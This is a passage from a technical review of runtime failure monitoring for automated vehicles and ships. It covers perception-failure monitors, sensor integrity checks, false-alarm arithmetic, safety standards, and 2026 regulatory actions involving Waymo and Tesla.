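| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path more than 1 m to one side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
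| VAD: path touches the road edge and the human's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding activations to the outside information produced no statistically clear improvement in any test. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC changed by −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.008. This raises a doubt about LFA, because Keser and Knoll compared it with confidence scores but not with a monitor that also used the number, sizes and positions of the boxes. In one of their tests, which used DETR on BDD100K, confidence scores alone had a higher AUROC than either last-stage monitor and were only 0.007 below LFA. Advani and colleagues studied lanes and planned paths rather than missed vehicles, so their result does not settle the question for detectors, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with them.

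Heading errors are the clearest case of a monitor scoring well by detecting something easy that correlates with failure. VAD's heading was rarely wrong on straight roads and often wrong in turns, so a monitor that received only the route command, and nothing about the scene, had an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where heading errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance. The AUROC of 0.91 for activations therefore mostly reflects the ability to tell a turn from a straight road. The problem was milder for sideways errors, for which the best AUROC fell to about 0.70 on strongly curved paths, where more than half of the frames were failures.

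Distance from the human driver's path is also a poor measure of danger, because it includes differences in speed. A car that drives slightly slower than the human did can count as a failure. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's planned positions were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's, while only 32% were more than a metre to one side. Passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to predict, but the monitors' AUROC for this was only about 0.70, which means they ranked a dangerous frame below a harmless one about three times in ten.

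The monitors still had some practical value. VAD failed on 31% of frames, where failure meant a path more than 2 metres off on average or a new collision. Discarding the fifth of frames with the highest alarm scores reduced the failure rate to 20% when the monitor used activations and 17% when it used outside information. But the monitors' highest AUROCs were for detecting disagreement with a human driver, and much of that disagreement was predictable from the manoeuvre.

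The VAD tests replayed recorded drives, so the planned paths never controlled the car. The LaneSegNet measure covers only the lanes that the program drew and that matched a real one. A frame in which the program drew one lane accurately and missed three others counted as a success, so the measure does not test the ability to notice missed lanes.

### Disagreement between outputs

Comparing two sensors can reveal a missed object. If the lidar detects an object that the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong, and the system can check the position the lidar reported.

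*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the outputs of its perception networks. Its "Function Monitor" calculates a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It discards objects outside the zone, because sensors with different ranges and fields of view would otherwise constantly produce mismatched readings of irrelevant objects. For the remaining objects, it compares the class, distance and size reported by each network, and raises a flag if the differences exceed limits that engineers derived from a hazard analysis. A separate "Anomaly Monitor" checks camera images for unfamiliar objects or behaviour.

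The team tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. In one test, they attached a poster of a car to a box and placed it on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network returned a few points without a class. When the poster entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. In the other, an actor lay in the car's path, a posture absent from the training data. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the person, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the network on that recording, it recognised the person lying there and the monitor raised no flag.

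These were staged demonstrations, and Aslam and colleagues do not give rates of false alarms or missed failures. They also tested the retrained network on nearly the same scene it had just learned, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect other people lying on other roads. When the main networks are unreliable, the design can fall back on a method that finds objects from the geometry of lidar points, without machine learning, but the team has not yet tested the switch to it.

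Their design requires a majority of the perception networks to confirm each object in the zone, but the test car had only two networks. When two outputs disagree, a monitor can detect a fault but cannot identify which output is wrong. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) worked out how many faults a given set of checks can identify. They adapted a computer science theory for finding faulty processors, which represents outputs as points in a diagram and each consistency check as a line between two points. The system can diagnose κ faults if the check results identify all the faulty outputs whenever there are no more than κ of them.

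Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report whether there is a tyre in the lane, and a monitor compares each pair of reports. If the camera alone misses the tyre, the camera–lidar and camera–radar checks fail and the lidar–radar check passes. Assuming at most one sensor is at fault, it must be the camera.

Now suppose the camera and the radar both miss the tyre, so they agree with each other and disagree with the lidar. A false lidar detection would produce the same pattern, so a monitor that assumed one fault would reject the lidar's output, which is the only correct one. Three outputs can identify one fault but not two. In general, identifying κ faults requires at least 2κ + 1 outputs, because with fewer, the faulty outputs could agree with each other and equal or outnumber the correct ones.

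If all three sensors miss the tyre, every check passes, which is another reason to combine sensors with different weaknesses.

Antonante and colleagues' analysis also includes checks that compare successive frames. A car 40 metres ahead cannot disappear within a tenth of a second. If the detector suddenly stops reporting it and nothing has moved in front of it, either the earlier detection was false or the detector has now missed the car.

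A crash on 8 May 2026 shows why that exception matters. A Waymo car stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo recalled its fleet over this behaviour and completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One possible remedy is for the car to keep obeying the officer's last signal until it sees the officer again, but it could then wait for someone who has already left.

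### Rare failures and false alarms

Failures were common in these researchers' data but should be far rarer in a vehicle fit to carry passengers. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor catches nearly every failure. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 contains a failure, and that a monitor catches 95% of failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of frames without one. In 100,000 frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and raise 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 frames. Only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms would be real. At ten frames per second, the 100,000 frames would span almost three hours, with an alarm about every two seconds on average.

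The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *π* is the share of frames with a failure, *d* is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of sound frames that raise a false alarm. If 31% of frames were failures, as in the VAD data, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. To make even half of them real at 1 failure in 1,000 frames, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

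One remedy is to act only when an alarm persists, for example for three successive frames. If each failure lasts at least that long and the results in different frames are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the share of failures caught falls to 0.95³, or 86%. About 87% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Successive frames are rarely independent, though, as with repeated detections of the same patch of tar. If a false alarm has a 5% chance of occurring in the first frame and an 80% chance of recurring in each later one, three in a row occur in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2% of cases, and fewer than 3% of the resulting alarms are real. Requiring an alarm to persist removes brief, random alarms but does little when a monitor is consistently wrong about the same scene.

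Using several frames also takes time. At ten frames per second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The tenth arrives after 0.9 seconds, when the car has travelled 12.5 metres. The car with the possible tyre 60 metres ahead had only 2.6 seconds before it had to brake, so waiting for ten frames would use about a third of that time.

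The other remedy is to ignore alarms that do not affect the planned path, as the Safe Zone does. Suppose nine out of ten false alarms concern places the car will not reach, and the failures of interest all lie on its path. The false alarm rate then falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 1.9% to 16%. This remedy works only for monitors that give the position of a suspected failure, so it would not help LFA in its published form.

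A small zone also delays the alarm. If the zone extends only as far as the car's stopping distance, about 24 metres at 50 km/h, the car must brake as soon as a disagreement enters it, with no time to check again. A longer zone gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. A zone that covers only the lane ahead also excludes a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb.

Even after these remedies, many alarms will be too unreliable to justify an emergency stop. They can still trigger less drastic responses, such as slowing slightly or saving the sensor data for engineers to examine. Both of Aslam and colleagues' monitors start a recording whenever they raise a flag.

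### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to AutoSpies, Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (number 26E086), lists eleven such entries, none of which caused a collision or injury: eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo said in the filing that the cars had not properly recognised and avoided the closed lanes.

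Waymo had already tried to fix a similar problem. It paused freeway rides in May after its cars had driven into construction zones, and it recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June. Freeway driving resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In NHTSA's report on the June recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this could happen because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

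A car that enters a closed zone has made a perception error only if it failed to recognise the zone. If it detected the closure and entered to avoid something else, a perception monitor would have nothing to flag. Engineers would instead need a check on the planned path, such as a rule against entering a closed lane except to avoid a worse danger.

These monitors might also miss closures that the software failed to recognise. Keser and Knoll trained LFA on missed vehicles and people, so it had no examples of missed closures. A detector of unfamiliar input might respond to unusual machinery, but much of a closed lane can be ordinary, empty road. Comparing the camera's output with a stored map would not help if the map showed the lane as open and the camera software missed the cones, because the two would agree.

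There are also too few known cases to test a new monitor thoroughly. If engineers replayed the data from all 11 entries and the monitor caught every one, they still could not rule out that it misses nearly a quarter of such cases, because a monitor that catches only 76% of them would pass this test about one time in twenty. Simulated closures could provide many more cases, but the engineers would have to show that the simulations resemble real closures.

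California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November, before the recall, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV announced the ban on 17 November and cited two incidents. Three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

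Press reports give different dates for these incidents. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the encounter with the patrol to the next day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places both in the previous week. The later date for Burlingame is probably right, because Waymo's filing lists three entries on 9 November.

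Patrol officers noticed the error on Interstate 280 as it happened. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Waymo has since stopped freeway rides in all its US markets, and it was still working on a fix for closed lanes when it announced the recall, The Straits Times reported. The DMV will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News.

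## How are the sensors checked while the vehicle moves?

A detector can miss a car because its network failed on a good image or because mud on the lens hid the car. A monitor that uses only the network's activations may not distinguish these causes, so vehicles also check their sensors. The goal is sensor integrity, which means having a justified degree of trust in a sensor's output and a timely warning when that trust is no longer justified.

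A start-up test is not enough, because some faults appear only later. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, such as a processor damaged by overheating, from transient ones, such as a single bit of data flipped by electromagnetic interference. Intermittent faults come and go, like a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. A start-up test should find the damaged processor, but it may miss the lidar fault, which might not appear until the car has been in the sun for an hour.

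### Power, clocks and plausible values

The simplest check is whether a sensor is on. Its electronics measure supply voltage, current and temperature, and it sends a short "heartbeat" message at fixed intervals, typically ten or more times a second. Each message carries a counter, so the receiver can detect lost messages, and a checksum (a number calculated from the message's contents), so it can detect whether the contents changed in transit.

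Suppose a lidar sends a heartbeat message every 100 milliseconds and the monitor declares a failure after three missing messages. The monitor then takes about 0.3 seconds to notice a dead lidar, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres. Acting on one missing message would be faster, but a brief disturbance on the cable would then disable a healthy sensor. The heartbeat shows only that the electronics are running, so a camera with a sticker over its lens still passes this check.

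Timestamps show how old the data are. If an image is 100 milliseconds older than the software assumes, a car at 50 km/h is 1.4 metres closer to a stationary object ahead than the software calculates. Delayed perception data significantly raised the odds of a collision in Nascimento and colleagues' simulated junction crossings. The system therefore compares the timestamp of every frame with its own clock and discards frames that are too old.

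A camera can also freeze while its transmitter keeps attaching new timestamps to the same picture. Electronic noise changes the pixel values slightly from one frame to the next, even in a parked car, so a working camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. Software can compare the checksums of successive frames and raise an alarm after a few identical ones. This check would miss a constant delay between the exposure and the timestamp, because the images would keep changing and appear recent.

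Range checks test whether each value and its rate of change are physically possible. If the car's reported speed falls from 50 km/h to zero in a tenth of a second, the implied deceleration is 139 metres per second squared. Braking on a dry road can reach only about 10, so unless the car has hit something, the signal is wrong. The check takes very little computation and can run on every measurement, but it misses wrong values that are physically possible. For example, a speed signal that reads 5% low shows 47.5 km/h when the car is travelling at 50, and only a comparison with another source can reveal the error.

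### Dirty lenses and glare

Software can find dirt on a lens by dividing the image into tiles and measuring the contrast in each one several times a second. Dirt lowers the contrast, but clear sky and the side of a white lorry also have little contrast. These move through the image as the car drives, while dirt stays in the same tiles, so the software needs at least a few seconds of driving to identify dirt reliably. It can detect glare from a single frame by counting the pixels that have reached their maximum brightness.

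Such a monitor can miss small patches of dirt. A patch that hides one degree of the view covers about a metre at a distance of 60 metres, enough to conceal a pedestrian. In an image 60 degrees wide and 40 degrees high, it occupies roughly 0.04% of the area, so an alarm set to trigger when 5% of the image is blocked would not go off. A thin, even film of dirt is also hard to identify because, like haze, it lowers contrast across the whole image.

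In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested a fault monitor for surveillance cameras. It deliberately looks only for a loss of texture when something covers the lens and for an abrupt change in brightness. On one public collection of recordings, it caught 66.7% of the kinds of faults it was designed to detect and 1.6% of other faults. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of fault-free recordings.

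Nine hours without a false alarm is a short test for a vehicle, because the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car with ten cameras could have more than three false alarms an hour. A monitor built for surveillance cameras, which usually stay still, would also need new tests on a moving car, where brightness changes abruptly at bridges and tunnels. Ma and colleagues also worked out which settings stop the monitor's alarm for abrupt brightness changes from ever triggering, because another rule suppresses alarms while brightness changes rapidly.

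A trained classifier can cover more kinds of fault. *VALISENS* (2025) describes one that sorts raw images from automotive cameras into classes such as bad weather, a lens blocked by dirt, ice or condensation, and permanent defects in the image sensor. The developers trained it on public driving data, recordings from reliability tests and faults they created physically. They then drove with clear, broken and partly leaf-covered lenses and measured how well the car still detected objects. The driving test matters because classifying a leaf correctly doesn't show whether the car can still see a cyclist past it.

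*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) identifies the shortage of labelled examples of dirty lenses as an obstacle for the whole field. The supplier Valeo partly eased this shortage with WoodScape, the first published collection of soiled driving images. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling patterns to the nuScenes city recordings. To simulate dirt, its software divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid, places patches at random within each cell and makes them more prominent where the background is bright. Engineers can repeat the same test with dirt and water at three levels of severity, but a system that passes may still fail on real mud.

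### Lidar in fog, radar under snow

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. For an object wider than the laser beam, the strength of the returning light is proportional to

*e*^(−2*αR*)/*R*²

where *R* is the distance and *α* measures how quickly the fog absorbs and scatters light. When visibility is 100 metres, *α* is about 0.03 per metre. A lidar that can just detect a dark car at 200 metres in clear air then detects it at only about 48 metres.

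The vehicle can estimate this loss from the lidar's data. It measures how far ahead the road surface still reflects pulses, how strong the reflections are, and how many scattered points appear in the first few metres, where droplets reflect the light. A lidar typically completes ten sweeps a second, but the software has to average several sweeps because passing traffic also changes the counts.

Averages can hide the most dangerous part of the loss, because road signs and number plates have reflective coatings that stay bright in moderate fog after a dark tyre has already disappeared. A fog bank further ahead is also easy to miss, because an absence of returns looks the same as open space. A wet road seems to disappear even in clear air, because it reflects pulses away from the car like a mirror.

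Radar penetrates fog well, but wet snow, ice or mud on its cover can absorb much of the signal. To detect a blockage, a monitor can measure reflections from the cover and count echoes from roadside objects such as barriers and signposts. An unblocked radar also receives few echoes on an empty road across flat country, so the monitor may need a minute or more of driving to determine whether the radar is blocked.

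Partial blockage is harder to notice than complete blockage. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a layer of snow that removes 90% of the signal over the round trip reduces the range by only 44%, for example from 200 metres to 112. Nearby cars still produce strong echoes, so the radar will pass a check that only tests whether it is detecting anything.

### Drift in sensor alignment

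To combine data from a camera and a lidar, software must know exactly where each one points. A knock in a car wash or a bracket that bends in the heat can change a sensor's angle. If a camera turns by one degree, everything it detects at 60 metres shifts sideways by about a metre, which can make a parked car appear to be in the lane. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulations, rotating the perceived positions significantly raised the odds of a collision. Shifting them in a straight line reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle, but did not raise the odds of a collision to a statistically significant degree.

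To check a camera against a lidar, software projects the lidar's points onto the image. The outline of a parked van, for example, should line up with the van's edges in the image. The software tries small rotations and finds the one that gives the best match. To check a radar, it can use stationary objects. An object at an angle *θ* from the direction of travel should approach at the car's speed multiplied by cos *θ*, so a consistent deviation shows that the radar points in the wrong direction.

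A single frame gives a poor estimate. Averaging 100 independent estimates reduces a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees to 0.05 degrees, but takes 100 seconds at one usable scene per second. The check therefore works well for slow drift but responds late to a sudden knock. It also misses a rotation that both sensors share. If the roof rack that holds the camera and the lidar twists, their data still match, but both sensors give the wrong position for the road.

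### The residual test

Tracking software predicts where an object will be when the next measurement arrives. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual, also called the innovation. Engineers can apply the same test to two sensors by treating one sensor's measurement as the prediction for the other. The size of the difference means little on its own, because half a metre is a large error for a lidar and a small one for a camera judging distance. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) therefore scales it by the error that engineers expect:

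NIS = *r*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *r*

Here *r* is the list of differences, one for each direction, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes their expected size and how far they vary together. If the errors in the two directions are independent, the formula becomes

NIS = (*r*₁/*σ*₁)² + (*r*₂/*σ*₂)²

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the expected standard deviations of the differences along the road and across it.

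Suppose a lidar and a radar measure the position of the same car, and their measurements differ by 1.5 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it. The lidar's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction, and the radar's have one of 0.4 metres. The combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres, so the statistic is (1.5/0.5)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 9 + 1 = 10.

If both sensors work properly and their errors follow a bell curve, the statistic follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it exceeds a value *x* with probability *e*^(−*x*/2). With working sensors, it stays below the limit of 5.99 in 95% of checks and reaches 10 or more in only 0.7%. The test therefore flags a disagreement but does not identify which sensor is wrong.

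A 95% limit is too sensitive for continuous use. At ten comparisons a second, working sensors would exceed it about once every two seconds for each object. Raising the limit to 32.2 reduces the chance of a false alarm to one in ten million per comparison, but the sensors must then differ by 2.8 metres along the road before the test raises an alarm.

Adding up successive results makes the test more sensitive to small, steady errors. If one sensor is always 0.5 metres off along the road, a single comparison exceeds the 95% limit only 13% of the time. The sum of 50 comparisons has a 95% limit of 124.3, and the same error pushes it over that limit about 90% of the time. The 50 comparisons take five seconds, and the calculation assumes that their random errors are independent.

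The test also depends on the expected errors being right. If the software assumed a combined standard deviation of 1 metre instead of 0.5, the statistic in the example would be 2.5 and the test would miss the fault. The test can also miss slow drift, because a tracker uses each measurement to update its next prediction. If a sensor's error grows by a centimetre at a time, the prediction moves with it and the residual stays small.

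Nor can the test detect an error that both sensors share. Suppose the true position is *p*, both sensors have the same error *b*, and their random errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂. The residual is

(*p* + *b* + *e*₁) − (*p* + *b* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂

If two sensors have the same error, it cancels out when their readings are compared, whether it is 10 centimetres or 10 metres. This can happen when both use the same faulty clock or are mounted on the same twisted roof rack. Finding the error requires a comparison with something that does not share its cause, such as a stored map or satellite positioning.

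### Satellite positioning

Engineers treat integrity more formally in satellite positioning, using methods they developed largely for aircraft. A receiver cannot measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. The alert limit is the largest error the vehicle can tolerate. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so its sideways alert limit can be at most 0.8 metres. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the vehicle must stop relying on the position.

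The integrity risk is the probability that the error becomes too large without a timely warning. The designer sets it in advance, for example at one in ten million per hour, and the receiver calculates a protection level to match. If errors follow a bell curve, a probability of one in ten million corresponds to 5.33 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres therefore gives a protection level of 0.53 metres, which is within the 0.8-metre limit, so the car may use the position. A standard deviation of 0.2 metres gives a protection level of 1.07 metres, so the car may not use the position, although its actual error is probably much smaller than 0.8 metres.

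The dangerous case is when the true error is above the alert limit but the protection level is below it. If the protection level is 0.53 metres and the true error is 1.2 metres, the car has crossed the lane line, but no alarm sounds because the protection level is still within the limit. At a risk of one in ten million per hour, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would have about one such event a year on average, since it would accumulate ten million hours in 333 days.

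Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses a residual test to check for faulty satellite signals. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. Four measurements always fit some position exactly, so they can't reveal a fault. With five satellites, a single faulty signal makes the measurements inconsistent. With six, the receiver can identify the faulty one by leaving out each satellite in turn to find the five that agree. Some errors are too small for this test to detect, so the protection level also includes the largest position error that an undetected fault could plausibly cause.

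Basic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time, which is reasonable for an aircraft under open sky. In a city street, tall buildings can reflect several signals at once, and the delayed signals may be consistent with one another yet give a wrong position. False signals broadcast to mislead receivers, a particular threat to ships, can have the same effect. A car can guard against these errors by comparing its satellite position with its wheel speeds and with the position found by matching its lidar data to a stored map.

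### From a fault to a response

If mud splashes onto the front camera of a driverless car, the simplest response is to spray and wipe the lens and repeat the check. Meanwhile, the planner has to treat the area hidden by the mud as unobserved rather than empty.

If the lens is still dirty, the system can stop using the camera. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, when the Function Monitor flags a perception network as inconsistent, the software excludes that network before combining the others' results. This keeps bad data out of the combined result but leaves fewer outputs to compare when the next fault occurs.

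What the remaining sensors can measure matters more than how many there are. Lidar and radar can still detect the vehicle ahead when the camera is blocked, but neither can detect the colour of a traffic light. If no other camera covers the same view, the car can continue along a road without signals but should not enter a junction that has them.

*REVIVE* (2026) describes another option, software that restores the image from a camera whose lens someone has deliberately covered or smeared. The restored image goes to the object detector. If confidence in the restoration is low, the car should instead rely on its other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop safely. This caution is sensible because the image contains no information about a pedestrian completely hidden by an opaque patch, and the software can fill that patch with plausible road.

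A loss of range calls for a lower speed. If fog has reduced the lidar's range to 48 metres, the car needs half a second to react and it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*²/8 = 48

The answer is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. That is fast enough for most city streets but may be dangerously slow on a freeway, where other drivers may not expect it. The system should then exclude freeways from its operational design domain until the fog clears. If the car is already on a freeway, it has to leave at the next exit or reach a minimal risk condition, preferably off the carriageway.

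When Aslam and colleagues' system cannot resolve a problem, it transfers control and responsibility for safety to a person in a remote control centre. That person can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. The vehicle's system takes over again only after the person confirms that the problem is solved. Similarly, when recovery is automatic, a sensor should pass its checks for some time before the system relies on it again. Otherwise, an intermittent fault will switch the sensor on and off repeatedly.

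All of this has to happen before the fault causes harm. Suppose a car at 50 km/h loses its view of the lane and drifts at an angle of two degrees. It moves sideways at 0.48 metres per second and crosses the 0.8 metres of spare room in just under 1.7 seconds. A heartbeat monitor that responds in 0.3 seconds leaves time to act, but a blockage check that needs a minute is too slow, so the car must be able to keep its lane without that sensor from the start.

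### Faults and limitations

Two standards divide this work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken wire, a flipped bit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns foreseeable misuse and the limitations of systems that are working properly, such as a working camera dazzled by low sun.

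Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. Without a driver aboard, avoidance is harder and the grade tends to rise toward D. For grade D, the target is that at least 99% of safety-related hardware failures, weighted by how often they occur, either cause no danger by themselves or are covered by a safety mechanism. Engineers can test these mechanisms by deliberately cutting the power, freezing a frame or corrupting a message, and measuring how long the monitor takes to respond.

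There is no equivalent list of limitations. Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. They analyse the sensors' weaknesses, search for conditions that trigger them, and drive in varied surroundings to find more. Aslam and colleagues object that both standards assume complete, well-defined requirements, which developers often cannot write for software that learns from examples. Developers cannot, for instance, specify in pixels what every pedestrian looks like.

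Dirt on a lens shows why a vehicle needs both kinds of analysis. The camera still works under the mud, so the loss of vision is a limitation under ISO 21448. If the washer pump then fails to start, that is a fault under ISO 26262. A blockage monitor can also fail in either way, because its program may crash or may run as designed with a threshold that is too high.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

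The US road safety regulator is investigating whether a monitor of this kind works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system rather than an automated driving system in SAE International's sense, because a person in the driver's seat must supervise it at all times and be ready to intervene. Since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, FSD has relied on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. A "degradation detection system" is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor.

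NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), having identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. On the same day, it opened an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

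In the crashes the investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system detected no degradation or gave the driver too little time to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

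A correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the driver to act. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 48 metres even if the driver reacts instantly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, therefore asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, to alert the driver after recognising it, and to disengage after the alert. The letter adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they had to intervene.

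The form of the alert may have contributed. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It has also asked what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Fewer alerts could be reasonable, because a driver who hears a chime at every patch of low sun will soon ignore it, but Tesla would need test results to justify the choice.

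Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. The July letter includes a request for the tests behind that technique.

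These findings are not yet a ruling that the cars have a defect. The nine crashes show that late or missing warnings occur on real roads, but not how common they are, because they exclude journeys on which a timely alert prevented a crash. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla told the investigators that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all of them consistently.

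Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

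The investigation was still an engineering analysis when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported on a 13 October crash in Fairfield, California. A Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. If his account is accurate, even an early visibility warning might not have helped, because the system's only fallback was the driver, who was asleep.

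## What is different on a vessel?

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Under Rule 7, a crew that is unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume that there is one, and must not rely on scanty information, especially from radar. An automated ship that follows these rules cannot discard a faint echo just because its confidence score is below a cut-off.

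Governments agreed the COLREG collision rules in 1972, when a lookout was a person on the ship. The IMO code for autonomous ships allows remote operators to keep watch from shore, but the ship must still comply with COLREG and be as safe as a conventional one. Its instruments therefore have to detect what a lookout on board would see and hear.

### Instruments in place of eyes and ears

Radar is a ship's main long-range sensor, and it works in darkness and fog. Its antenna typically turns once every 2.5 seconds. The IMO's 2004 performance standards for ship radar set minimum detection distances for calm water. The common X-band type must detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage at 11 nautical miles (20.4 km), but a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at only 3.4 nautical miles (6.3 km).

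Small wooden and plastic boats are harder to detect in rough water. They reflect much less than steel ships, and the waves around them also send back echoes, called sea clutter, which are strongest close to the ship. Radar software usually compares each echo with the average strength of those around it and keeps only the ones that stand out. In a standard textbook model, where the boat's echo and the clutter both fluctuate at random, the chance of detecting the boat in one sweep is

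*d* = *f*^(1/(1 + *s*))

where *f* is the chance that clutter alone passes the threshold at a given spot, and *s* is the average strength of the boat's echo divided by that of the clutter.

Suppose *f* is 1 in 10,000. The radar detects a steel ship whose echo is 100 times as strong as the clutter in 91% of sweeps, but it detects a small boat whose echo is five times as strong as the clutter in 22%. Raising *f* to 1 in 100 increases detection of the boat to 46% of sweeps. If clutter covers 100,000 spots on the radar image, it also increases the number of false echoes per sweep from 10 to 1,000.

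A slow ship can wait for more radar sweeps instead of lowering its detection threshold. If the software requires three detections in roughly the same place, the boat has a 37% chance of meeting that requirement in 10 sweeps (25 seconds) and a 97% chance in 30 sweeps (75 seconds). At 15 knots, the ship travels about 580 metres in 75 seconds. The calculation assumes that sweeps are independent, but a large breaking wave can produce an echo in several sweeps in a row.

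The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a second source of information. Large ships must carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while they are under way. AIS can reveal a ship behind a headland, where radar cannot reach. However, many fishing boats and yachts have no transmitter, and crews that have one can switch it off. The position normally comes from the other ship's satellite receiver, so if that receiver is wrong, the broadcast position is too.

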